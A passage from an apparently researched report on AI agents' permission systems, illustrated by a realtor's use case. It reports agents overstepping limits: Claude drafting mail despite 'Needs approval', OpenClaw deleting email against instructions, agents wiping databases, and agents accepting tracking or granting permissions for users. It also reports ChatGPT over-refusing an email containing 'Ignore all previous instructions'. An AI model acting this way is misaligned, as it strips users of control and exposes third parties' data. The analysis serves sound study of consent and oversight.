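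Sixteen people tried ConLeash and the usual buttons on different tasks. They chose a standing permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3 per cent with the usual buttons. ConLeash could then approve 41.9 per cent of the agent's actions without a new prompt. Fifteen of the 16 people preferred ConLeash.

These people committed to an answer far more readily than Yan's participants, who mostly chose "ask". This is plausibly because they were deciding about a concrete action and could see what their answer would cover, while Yan's participants had to set one rule for all spending before anything had happened. The comparison is loose, since nine of the 16 used AI agents daily and most had probably seen such prompts before. The published results cover which options people chose and how they rated them, but not whether people refused when the agent crossed a limit and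 ConLeash asked again. Yan's participants approved many such requests.

ConLeash also let people write firm prohibitions in their own words. It correctly enforced 45 of 48, and failed on ones that were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". It could not handle a rule against inviting outsiders to calendar events, because it could not express who counted as an outsider. Ruth's most important rule might be "never show a buyer anything from the seller's side". To enforce it, the software would need to have a record of which side each client is on in each sale.

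### Feeling in control

Yan's participants rated their control highly in all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, although the standing-rules group let through one and a half times as much overreach as the group that approved every action. In the ConLeash study, people using the usual buttons gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 to the statement that they understood what they were authorising. The researchers then described four cases in which an ordinary "Always allow" led to something worse, and in each case most people had not expected the outcome.

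More information can widen this gap. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that lets users review what an agent has done and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display. The sample was small and participants were checking finished answers to questions, so the result is only a warning about designs like the ledger.

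A confirmation prompt can be useful even if people seldom refuse. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students a working agent, OpenClaw, and had them use it to email a professor from a test account. The agent sent the email without showing a preview. Most students considered the message adequate or good, yet all 20 named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One student had told the agent to send the email but still expected it to stop first, because they might have wanted to change the wording.

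The students seem to have wanted a last look at the message more than a chance to refuse it. Counting refusals, as Yan and Hossain's team do, doesn't measure that benefit. A prompt may help Ruth most by letting her read a draft addressed to the Okafors before it goes out.

The students were much less concerned about the agent reading. They rated how much they wanted it to ask first on a five-point scale, averaging 4.65 for the email and 2.85 for a search through a folder that included financial records. The files were invented, and a student looking through her own papers has no clients to protect. If Ruth has the same instinct, she will want the assistant to ask before it sends a seller's lowest price to someone, but she may not think to have it ask before it reads the email containing that price.

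### How much overreach passes in a day

By a rough calculation from Yan's rates, out of seven overreach attempts in a day, an average of 2.8 went ahead for each person asked to approve every action (7 × 0.403) and 3.2 for each person under model review (7 × 0.461). With standing rules, an average of 4.2 went ahead, of which the person approved 3.8 and 0.4 ran automatically.

Seven attempts in 18 actions is far more than most people would tolerate from a real assistant. If Ruth's assistant overreached once per working day, and she behaved like the average participant, over 250 days the totals would be:

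- about 101 overreach actions with a prompt for every action
- about 115 with model review
- about 151 with her own standing rules

Some of these would be as harmless as confirming a flight. She would probably be stricter than Yan's participants because real clients and real money would be at stake, but after a year of prompts she could be less attentive than they were, since they saw 18 at most. In real use, people approve 97 per cent of the prompts from the coding agent Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, although most of those prompts are probably routine. In an Anthropic test described by the developer site Hyrax, testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

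The calculation also assumes that Ruth gets a prompt. People who were asked to approve every action said yes to the two read-only actions 35 per cent of the time. At one attempt per working day, that would be 88 approvals a year. If her assistant can read without asking, as ChatGPT can under its "Allow read actions" setting, all 250 attempts would go ahead.

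## How current products ask for, record and withdraw permission

Whether Ruth's assistant asks her for permission depends on how its maker designed it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and reviewed 21 permission systems that researchers and developers had proposed since 2024. They divide a permission system into three stages: what the user specifies, how the software turns that into a rule, and how it enforces the rule while the agent works.

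Suppose Ruth wants her assistant to ask before it emails a client. She might choose "ask" from a menu or type the instruction in her own words. The software then has to turn this into a rule about particular tools. A rule that covers only sending, replying and forwarding would miss calendar invitations, which can also put an email in the client's inbox. Finally, ordinary code, a second language model or Ruth herself, answering a prompt, has to stop the agent when it tries to use a tool the rule covers. An error at any of these stages could let an email out, and Ruth may never see the rule the software made.

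### Five products in May and June 2026

Michael and Roesner set up new accounts, connected two chatbots to a test Gmail account, and gave two desktop agents access to a folder of files. The fifth product, a browser agent, had no permissions for them to grant. The researchers tried ordinary tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again.

| Product | What the user could choose | Who decided while the agent worked |
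| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | The user, or sometimes a model without telling her |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Yes or no to each action; no approval in advance | The user, though OpenAI's safety checks could also refuse |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Prompts by default, or automatic review for a whole session | The user, or a model if she switched automatic review on |
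| Claude Cowork | Permission to read or delete files in a folder | The user, whose answer lasted for that session |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing | The model |

Claude created a draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for creating drafts. According to the browser's console log, Claude had tagged the step "approvalRequired: false". When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

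The label "Needs approval" implies that Ruth will see each such action first, but a model might answer for her, and she had no way to know that. She also couldn't choose a setting that did what the label described, because the only others were "Always allow" and "Blocked". In Claude's defence, the researchers had asked for an email, an unsent draft harms nobody, and Ruth's human assistant, Marcus, would have gone ahead too.

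ChatGPT's agent mode works in a remote browser, and Michael and Roesner found no permission settings for it. It opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT's chat mode needed permission to use the same mailbox. The restriction covered only the connector, not the account itself. If Ruth had set her connector to ask every time and then let a browser agent into the same account, her setting wouldn't have applied to the agent.

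Both companies have since changed their documentation. OpenAI now describes the "Always allow" button and the setting for reading without asking, neither of which Michael and Roesner found there in June. Anthropic now discloses automatic review, which it calls Auto mode. Its promise to ask first outside that mode covers sending mail but not drafting it, so the draft Michael and Roesner saw wouldn't have broken the promise.

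### Automatic review by a model

In automatic review, a language model decides whether an action can go ahead without asking the user. In June, Codex's version was off by default, and users who turned it on could turn it off at any time, but it applied to either every tool in the session or none.

A model can also make permissions stricter. When Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email containing "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase typical of prompt injection, it refused on safety grounds. This was a false alarm, because they did want to send the email. But a reviewer that can only refuse an action or refer it to Ruth never gives consent on her behalf, as one that approves actions does.

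Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a model reviewing an agent's actions shouldn't make the final decision. Two of their reasons would still apply if models improved. First, the user's request often omits information the decision depends on. If Ruth asks for a Saturday showing, a reviewer can't tell from her request that the seller hasn't yet told his tenants about the sale, and that the assistant therefore mustn't email them. Second, text planted to fool the agent may also fool the reviewer. This reason is weaker because a developer can limit what the reviewer reads, though Wang and colleagues think that works only for narrow decisions.

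They also appeal to industry practice, since none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 used "intent anchoring", where software checks each action against the user's original request. Later developments have weakened that argument. Within weeks, Claude was approving a draft because it had inferred permission from the request, and Anthropic has since made model review the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. The count of zero may have been too low even in April, because it relied on public documents, which can omit mechanisms.

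Model review may well prevent more harm than review by a tired person. In the Anthropic test described earlier, people missed most dangerous commands, especially after many prompts. This gives Ruth a good reason to choose model review, if someone tells her that it exists and how often it is wrong. She would then be consenting to a standing rule, as she might with software that predicts her answers. She had not agreed to such a rule under the "Needs approval" setting of June 2026.

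### From a sentence to a rule

The 21 proposed systems pursue three aims between them. Twelve try to ask little of the user. Eleven aim for formally grounded rules, written in a notation with an exact meaning. Twelve aim for deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user's own answer settles each case, so the outcome doesn't vary with a model's judgement. None of the systems fully achieves all three aims.

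The first two aims are the hardest to combine. Of the twelve low-effort systems, six let people write rules in everyday language, and most of the others predict what the user would want. Only two of the twelve also have a formal notation. A system with a formal notation has to translate Ruth's sentence into it, and the translation can lose parts of what she wrote. Wang and colleagues cite the system AgentSpec, whose automatic rule writer produced 71 per cent of the necessary rules. At that rate, if Ruth's instructions needed ten rules, about three would be missing, and she would have to read the notation to find out which.

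Michael and Roesner single out two systems as the closest. AC4A lets the user type a rule or pick one from a list, but its designers don't define the underlying notation. PRUDENTIA has formal rules and enforces them reliably, but it relies on asking the user frequent questions. Michael and Roesner consider closing the gap "eminently achievable" because several systems already combine two of the aims. That seems optimistic given the AgentSpec figure, because software that reliably applies a mistranslated rule would still allow the wrong email to be sent.

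Nearly all of the proposals also assume that the company providing the agent is trustworthy. Only GAAP treats it as a possible adversary. This is a large omission for Ruth, because that company is the first outsider to receive her sellers' correspondence, which the sellers never agreed to share.

### What the prompts show

Most of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues examined are coding tools, computer-use agents or business platforms, so few resemble Ruth's assistant. Sixteen let someone limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 14 accept written rules.

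Permission prompts differ widely in what they tell the user. Wang and colleagues rank lowest the prompts that amount to "Allow this action?" with no context. Their two examples are the default prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, and the one in ChatGPT Actions, which lets custom versions of ChatGPT call outside services. OpenAI's newer card for connected apps names the app and the action. Claude Code shows the raw command by default, which helps almost no one except programmers. A few products show the exact changes to a file, or a summary that the user can expand.

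Permission prompts are most informative for file edits and whole plans. Prompts about single commands are far more common and tend to show the least information. Many products therefore seem to use something close to the least safe prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, which briefly described the next step.

LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers give users the option to edit an action before it runs, as well as to approve or reject it. For an email to the Okafors, being able to edit would probably help Ruth more than a longer explanation.

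### Withdrawing permission

Michael and Roesner had the most trouble withdrawing permission from Claude Cowork. Once they had let it read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to revoke that permission within the app. A new session started without it, but the old session stayed in the history and still had access when they reopened it, although the app's warning had led them to expect otherwise. The only ways they found to remove access were to use the computer's operating system, if it offers such a control, or to uninstall the app. A contractor who once let Cowork tidy a folder of homeowners' contracts would have no reason to suspect that the old conversation still had access to them.

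Ruth's Gmail grant is easier to end, because the assistant has to go through Google to reach her mail. When she removes access on her Google account page, Google stops accepting the assistant's token, whatever the assistant's own settings are. No outside company can do this for a folder on her own computer.

Withdrawal is also a weak point in the research proposals. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Michael and Roesner say the commercial products do better, but Wang and colleagues describe "scope creep", in which each "Always allow" adds to what the agent may do and nothing removes it. Their main text names only two products that support any narrowing of permissions, and their appendix adds Claude Code, whose settings the user can edit. The two assessments cover different things, since Michael and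 Roesner examined the settings menus of consumer products, where users can reverse a choice if they look for the option, while Wang and colleagues examined how permissions change during a session, when few people check those menus.

Few products help users check an agent's permissions. Wang and colleagues found no product that shows users how far their approvals have widened the agent's access over a session. A browser log recorded that Claude had skipped an approval, but the log was meant for developers.

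Zhang and Wang's *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization* (2026), a survey of 18 web agents, found similar problems. According to Michael and Roesner's summary, options for revoking access were often deceptive or missing, and permissions were too coarse. Zhang and Wang also distinguish the "interaction-level" authorisation that a user selects from the broader "system-level" authorisation that takes effect. When Ruth approves one reply to the Okafors, the interaction-level authorisation covers a single email, but the system-level authorisation is a token that can send any email and would remain unchanged if she refused the reply.

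### When Google's tick boxes don't appear

Only the account provider can limit what the token itself allows. Google's main tool for this is the item-by-item consent screen, which is always on for apps registered since 2019. Developers of older apps can switch it on, according to Google's guide, and Google has since extended it to Workspace add-ons and some web apps.

The tick boxes don't appear for the "Trusted" apps described earlier, apps that only sign users in, or apps that request a single permission and nothing else. When the boxes do appear, each one covers a whole scope. The gmail.modify scope combines reading and sending, so Ruth can grant access to her mail and calendar separately, but she can't let the assistant read her mail without also letting it send.

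Google tells developers to accept a partial refusal, turn off the affected feature, and ask again only when the user clearly tries to use that feature. It also advises them to explain each request before making it, because its research found that explanations increase "user trust and engagement". But the explanation that most increases trust may not inform Ruth best.

### Google's rules for agents, November 2026

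Google is changing how AI agents access Workspace accounts. Google (2026) opened its own MCP server for public testing in May. On 24 November it released eight MCP servers, for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and other services, and published new terms. Smith (2026) explains in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that agents will have to use these servers from 1 February 2027. Software without AI can connect as before. Developers themselves declare whether their software is an agent, and Google can restrict or remove the access of anyone who disguises one.

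The terms include rules on data that the consent screen leaves out. Developers may process Workspace data only "to fulfill active, user-authorized tasks", must delete it when the user disconnects, and may not train models on it. Google can also bar them from keeping memory indexes and user profiles built from the data for more than 30 days. The deletion rule could help Ruth, since OpenAI currently states that disconnecting a Google app doesn't automatically delete chats or saved memories. It is less clear whether a saved chat that quotes a client's email counts as Workspace data.

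The rule about tasks comes closest to what Ruth thought she was agreeing to. But it is a contract term between Google and the developer, and it doesn't change how the token works. The Gmail server can still search and read all 37,500 of her messages.

The servers are stricter about sending. When Smith wrote, two days after the release, the generally available Gmail server could create drafts but couldn't send, reply or forward. Google reserved those tools for partners and hadn't said who could become one. An assistant from a small developer could therefore only leave drafts for Ruth to send herself, which would let her check every message before it went out. Anthropic advertises that its connector can send and forward messages. Smith objects that an independent developer gets fewer tools than a large company even when the user has granted both the same scopes.

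Other critics object to the price. *Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents* (Parekh, 2026) reports that large users will pay $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 calls to Google's servers from 1 April, while Google's own assistant, Gemini, already has access. If each of Ruth's 40 monthly showing requests took 20 calls, the maker of her assistant would pay between 8 and 40 cents a month for her. A company with 100,000 customers like her would pay $8,000 to $40,000 a month before any free allowance, a noticeable expense for a start-up.

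The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the change could make agents harder to build. *Google quer controlar como agentes de IA acessam o Gmail* (Fraga, 2026) also lists security among the criticisms. Google presents the change as a security measure. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise*, by Google executives Thota and Calder (2026), describes unified security controls for companies' agents. The data rules do protect users, but they also give Google control over companies that compete with Gemini.

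### Accounts without an administrator

Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced policies for administrators alongside the servers. Earlier that year, in May, Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) had introduced a control centre where administrators can see how people use AI and set rules against data leaks. In August, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) had added auditing, access management and human-approval settings for agents that staff build without code.

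If Ruth works for a brokerage with a competent administrator, these controls help her clients, because someone other than the person hoping to save time can limit an agent's access, require approval before it acts and check the logs afterwards. Ruth may lose some choice. The brokerage may care more about its own liability than about protecting the lowest price one seller would accept, although the same precautions will often serve both.

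If she works alone from an ordinary Gmail account, she has no administrator and none of these controls. She could pay for Workspace and become her own administrator, but she would have to manage settings such as "trust rules" and "classification labels" that Google designed for IT staff. She would also be checking her own decisions. A contractor with four employees and no IT support is in much the same position.

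Sole traders therefore depend on defaults and on rules that bind developers whoever the customer is. Google's November data rules bind developers in this way, so they may matter more to Ruth, who works alone, than all the administrators' settings. But she can't enforce them, because Google decides whether to investigate a developer, and she would have no easy way to discover that one had kept her clients' mail.

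### Filtering mail before it reaches the app

OAuthHub, a research system by Li and colleagues, narrows access without Google's help. Ruth would install it as a browser extension or a phone app. The developer of her scheduler would declare which data it needs and when, such as messages labelled "showings" every morning. OAuthHub would hold the broad Google permission, download the mail to her device, filter it there, and pass only the matching messages to the scheduler. The company behind the scheduler would never receive the token that opens the whole mailbox. The 100 participants in a test were 56 to 78 per cent less likely to refuse these narrower requests than the usual broad ones.

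The developer has to add a new login option and about 50 lines of code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that companies that make money from user data may not want to. The system also works only while Ruth's device is on. Li and colleagues found that fewer than 3 per cent of apps couldn't wait for that, and those apps had to respond when somebody else did something. An assistant that answers buyers as their emails arrive is one of these. If the Okafors wrote at midnight while Ruth's laptop and phone were off, the scheduler wouldn't receive their request until she switched one of them on.

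## Incidents and tests in which agents went beyond what the user meant

During 2026, several people said publicly that an AI agent had used their accounts or devices in ways they never meant to allow. One of them, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's Muse agent handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. Within a day, a stranger had turned up outside his home late at night.

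### A home address sent to a buyer

*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse accepted a man's offer, agreed to a pickup and sent him Robb's address. When he arrived, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about the sale.

When Robb first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which listed his address as the pickup location, he chose "always allow". He assumed that the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or giving out the address. Sharing the address had some justification, since people selling a keyboard do tell the buyer where to collect it, and Robb had entered the address for that purpose. But although he knew that Muse would talk to buyers, he had not understood that his standing rule also let it close a sale and decide when a stranger would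 come to his door.

Other parts of the episode were plain errors. Muse told a buyer that Robb was at home when he wasn't, which no permission would cover. For another item, it seemingly suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, and Meta acknowledged the mistake. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home*, Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address, but when he tested it with friends, Muse shared it again. If his account is right, he could not withdraw the permission by typing an instruction. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

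A similar rule could do more harm in Ruth's work. If she chose "always allow" for replies to showing requests, her assistant might tell a supposed buyer which afternoons the sellers are away.

### Bank balances in a company channel

Shane Mac, a technology founder and investor, had connected his bank account to Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The bot posted his balances in his executive team's Slack channel, along with a detailed list of his spending that included septic tank drains for a home gym. *Man Says He Was Mortified* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's complaint that the bot had posted "As me". The bot replied, "That's on me", and offered to delete the message, but deleting it would not undo the disclosure to colleagues who had already read it.

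*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to agents sharing one cloud computer, while *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (InternetUA, 2026) attributes it to confusion between chat names. Both could be true, since the shared computer may have given the agent access to the bank data and the confusion may have led it to post that data in the wrong chat.

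Grok Bot lets a user run several "Bots", perhaps one for expenses and another for recruiting. According to eesel's *Grok Bot explained*, a guide from a company with a competing product, the documentation says that all Bots on an account share one computer and one set of logins. SpaceXAI advertises that Bots can message each other and share context, so the user doesn't have to paste notes between chats. This sharing also makes it easier for information to end up in the wrong place.

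Mac could have understood each connection perfectly and still not foreseen this. A bank's permission page describes access to the bank, and Slack's describes access to Slack. Neither includes a warning that an agent with access to both can carry data from the bank to Slack. Mac needed to be told about this combined reach, but no single account provider is in a position to disclose it. Ruth would face the same problem if she connected her mailbox and her brokerage's group chat to one assistant. The assistant could then show a seller's lowest price to a colleague who represents the buyer.

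### An instruction to ask first

Ignorance is a less likely explanation for what happened to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety. As an experiment, she gave the agent OpenClaw control of her personal computer and told it to confirm with her before acting. It started deleting her email without asking and nearly wiped out the inbox, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*. She posted about the incident in February 2026.

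Yue's authorisation was probably as informed as any user's could be, and she had set a clear limit. But the limit was only a written instruction to the model, and evidently no other software blocked deletions she hadn't confirmed. Her problem was more a lack of control over the agent than a lack of understanding, although a lay user who typed the same instruction might well believe that it made unconfirmed deletions impossible.

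*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 public reports about agents and files, documents two ways that typed instructions fail. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model was working from, because the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room. A better model might fix the first problem, but it still couldn't follow an instruction that had been removed from its text. Sorting through years of email takes a long session, so instructions could be lost this way.

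Other users have also lost the chance to say no. InternetUA describes a shopper who wanted an agent to find, but not buy, a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned. The agent skipped the usual confirmation step, ordered one and paid with her refund. Even users who are watching an agent may not have time to intervene. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, was monitoring a coding agent when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds. People in Yan's experiment took about that long to answer one prompt.

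### Access that users deny having granted

A Meta employee who had Muse on her personal phone received a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) takes its title from her reaction. According to *Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026), she said she had certainly not given Muse access to her other apps and didn't remember it asking. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, similarly reported that Muse was watching notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without that specific permission. Meta's spokesperson replied that the feature is "entirely opt-in" and needs two separate settings, but Aten said he had granted neither.

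It is unclear from the published accounts who is right. Forgetting is plausible, as the study of Google users showed. But software can also reach data by a route the user never considered. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but the receiving phone must decrypt them for display, so an agent that can read the screen or the notifications may not need access to Signal itself.

In either case, the employee did not know what the agent could reach when it mattered, and her sister had not agreed to anything. Apple has accepted that the problem is general. In October it announced new Mac controls because agents were gaining access to mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", as Grantham-Philips reports.

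Other employees described messages that the permissions they had given Muse could not explain. One received a note about the weather and tides that ended with balances at two banks. Сизов lists these among balances that didn't belong to the employees who saw them. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports that staff feared Muse was mixing up conversations between accounts. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented the balances. If they were real, someone had given Muse permission to read a bank account, and it had disclosed the balances to a stranger.

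### 290 reports of mishandled files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looks for recurring causes in 290 reports, mostly by programmers, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

Missing or poorly informed user review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

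Not all of the 80 cases are failures of consent. A person who switches prompts off knows that the agent will stop asking, and the researchers note that leaving them on can mean hundreds of prompts in a session. But the person may still misjudge what will happen next. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had authorised deletion, but not on nearly that scale. The 31 cases with uninformative prompts are clearer failures of consent.

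The researchers did not identify user review as a cause in the other 185 reports, and better prompts alone would probably not have prevented many of these. Across all 290 reports, the model contributed to 168 and the software around it to 218. In 50 reports, the model understood the task but went beyond it. One agent, asked to find a file in a project, searched the user's entire home directory. Another, which was supposed to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. In 77 reports, a restriction on one tool failed because the agent could get the same result with a system command, much as ChatGPT's agent mode could open a mailbox whose connector required permission.

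Of the losses whose outcome was known, 40 per cent were permanent. The researchers therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the file system held the changes so that the user could reject them.

Holding back an agent's changes would suit a contractor who lets it tidy a folder of contracts. A drafts folder similarly holds back Ruth's outgoing mail. But reading a file can't be undone, and asking afterwards would be too late for client data, so the researchers' system asks before the agent opens sensitive files.

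### What public reports cannot count

The 290 reports record only things that went wrong, not how often agents handled files without trouble. The same is true of the much larger collection in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect. A language model picked out 4,367 posts describing 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 kinds.

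Agents acting outside the task made up 7.5 per cent of these failures, consequential actions without permission 4.2 per cent, and exposure of information 2.5 per cent. Users also complained about agents that asked too much (1.2 per cent). These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often each problem occurs per task.

Mittal and colleagues then tested whether people complain most about the failures they experience most. They asked 73 frequent users of agents to recall a failure, and only 36 described a specific one. Each person then read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and said which had happened to them. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, though nobody in the study had mentioned it unprompted. Across all 23 kinds, how commonly people had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often they recalled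 it (a correlation of −0.06, where 1 would mean the rankings matched exactly) or how often it appeared on Reddit (0.03).

Only one of the 14 participants had experienced an exposure of information. With so few people, the true share among users like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 31 per cent, and the count leaves out exposures that nobody noticed. Based on written scenarios, participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice, but the study didn't test whether they would catch a real one. Most of them worked in software or research, so Ruth might notice less.

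Press coverage is even more selective. Robb, Mac, Yue and Aten all had an audience or a prominent job. Ruth would have good reasons to keep a leak quiet, since publicising it would mean telling her clients and perhaps her licensing body. Some of the four were also experimenting, and Robb compared himself to a guinea pig, so they may have taken more risks than ordinary users do. Their expertise did not protect them, but people like Ruth may not have the same accidents at the same rate.

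News stories may not show how common disclosures like Robb's are. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November. If one download in 10,000 led to such a disclosure, there would be about 1,000, and if one in a million did, there would be about ten. Newspapers might carry the same few stories either way. According to Constantin (2026), in *An extreme privacy violation*, Meta describes the episodes its employees reported as isolated incidents and points out that staff test versions of Muse that the public doesn't have. Meta may be right, but checking would require counting how often agents acted and reviewing a random sample of those actions, and the companies hold the logs needed to do that.

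A single well-documented case can show that a kind of incident is possible, and sometimes how it happens. Mac's case shows that private bank data can reach colleagues without an attacker being involved, and Robb's links a disclosure to a particular setting. A designer can act on either case without knowing how often such incidents happen.

### Agents that answer the dialog themselves

An agent that operates a browser or phone can also click on permission dialogs. *Invisible Consent* (Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept or refuse tracking. The study gave agents based on six language models ordinary tasks on mock websites, such as checking the weather. A banner blocked each page until the agent dealt with it.

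Without any instruction about privacy, the agents accepted cookies in 84.5 per cent of the trials in which they answered the banner. When told "You MUST deny all cookies for user privacy", they still accepted in 14.4 per cent. This rate varied widely by model, with Claude Sonnet 4 accepting in 1.8 per cent of trials and GPT-4o-mini in 46.7 per cent. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so current agents may do better.

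The design of the banner also affected how often agents accepted. Agents under the instruction accepted a standard banner 5.2 per cent of the time, but accepted one with no button for refusing 46.7 per cent of the time, though they could have stopped instead. Without an instruction, agents accepted the standard banner 92.0 per cent of the time and one that stated the consequences 24.6 per cent of the time. Tricks that website designers developed for people, such as boxes ticked in advance, also worked on the agents.

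The user never sees the choice about tracking, so it is hard to say she consented to it. Saito and colleagues doubt that this would meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and informed. The tracking may still start, because the website's software receives the same signal as if she had clicked.

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how agents handle permission requests, which is closer to account access. The researchers gave agents 67 tasks in five Android apps and interrupted each task with a permission request. Some requests were necessary, such as notifications for an alarm, while others were not, such as microphone access so that the user could stop the alarm by voice. The researchers then repeated the tasks with a prompt that told the agent to identify the task and the permission, judge whether the permission was strictly necessary, and deny it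 if not.

| Model | Needed permissions granted | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed, with the extra prompt | Unneeded, with the extra prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 69.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen | 95.5% | 56.1% | 52.9% | 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74.2% | 26.8% | 27.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT | 67.6% | 25.6% | 16.2% | 0.0% |

At these rates, agents would grant from two or three of every ten unneeded requests (GPT) to seven (Gemini). The extra prompt stopped almost all of these approvals, but the agents also began refusing most of the requests they needed. On a small set of calendar tasks, some prompts did better with particular models, but none worked well for all four.

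The agents also relied too heavily on which app appeared to be asking for permission. During a calendar task, they granted 26 of 32 requests that appeared to come from the calendar app, but none of the otherwise identical requests that appeared to come from a music app. The app's name is some evidence that a request is related to the task, but the task may still not need the permission.

These were artificial dialogs in one test system, and the researchers decided which permissions counted as necessary. Three outside experts largely agreed with their labels. A user who likes voice control might want the microphone permission, but she could have granted it herself, and the agent didn't let her choose.

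Neither experiment used an OAuth consent screen. If Ruth's assistant works only through connectors, it can't approve a wider Google grant for her unless somebody gives it a tool to do so. Without such a tool, she is right that only she can widen the token's scopes, though her brokerage or the assistant's maker can still change what the product does with them. An agent in a browser where she is already signed in might be able to click Allow on a consent screen, unless Google asked for her password or another check. The cookie and phone results give no reason to assume that it would ask her first.

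Such a click would also make Google's record unreliable as evidence of effective consent, because the log could look the same even if Ruth had decided nothing. A contractor who asked a phone agent to set an alarm might later find microphone access switched on for the clock app, and the settings page might not show that he hadn't allowed it himself.

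## What real estate regulators require of licensees who use AI

If Ruth's AI assistant told a buyer the lowest price a seller would take, her regulator would probably hold her responsible, even if she had never decided to share it. American states license real estate agents, who generally work under a broker with a duty to supervise them. South Carolina has a binding rule specifically about AI. Regulators in California, North Carolina, Mississippi and Louisiana have published guidance, which mostly applies existing duties to AI. The Mississippi commission notes that its guidelines are not rules.

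### Who answers for the assistant

Since May 2024, the South Carolina Legislature's chapter governing licensees, *Real Estate Brokers, Brokers-in-Charge, Associates, and Property Managers*, has made them responsible for any work they produce with the help of AI (section 40-57-820). If they break the chapter's rules by using AI, the law treats it "as if the violation was committed directly by the licensee".

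Guidance from other regulators is similar. The California Department of Real Estate's *Artificial Intelligence in California Real Estate* (2026), a March advisory, makes the licensee and the responsible broker, not the technology provider, answerable for an AI tool's errors. The Mississippi Real Estate Commission's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Real Estate Licensees* (June 2026) and the Louisiana Real Estate Commission's *Chairman's Corner* (August 2026) also leave responsibility with the licensee. The North Carolina Real Estate Commission's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Real Estate* makes this point only about advertising. In New Zealand, the Real Estate Authority's *Generative AI guidance* warns agents that a tool's error is no defence.

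Regulators differ more on what a broker must supervise. California's department goes furthest, extending the broker's existing legal duty to supervise to the tools agents use, including AI software. Mississippi's commission wants brokers to know whether and how their agents use AI, and recommends a written policy. North Carolina's commission recommends policies, training and internal audits. The Louisiana note mentions the broker only as someone to ask for advice. South Carolina's AI section doesn't mention supervision, but the broker-in-charge is already responsible for the brokerage's compliance and must attend the hearing if the commission charges one of the brokerage's agents.

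None of these regulators tells brokers to check which apps their real estate agents have connected to their accounts. A broker who followed Mississippi's advice would find out by asking the agent, who might not remember, because only a Workspace account has an administrator who could see the connected apps.

### Work that requires a licence

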